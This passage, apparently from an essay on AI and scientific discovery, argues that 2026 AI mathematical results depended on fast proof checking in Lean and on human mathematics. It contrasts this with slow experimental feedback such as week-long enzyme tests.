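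The mathematical results of 2026 partly support them. The systems that produced those results made attempts, had them checked and tried again, which a pure predictor doesn't do. But they also drew on a vast amount of human mathematics. No system has reached problems like these from the axioms alone, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go from just the rules. AlphaProof could learn from 100 million proofs because Lean usually checks a proof within seconds. An agent that had to wait a week for each enzyme test would get about 50 results a year from one laboratory bench, so it would depend far more on what it had already learned from people.
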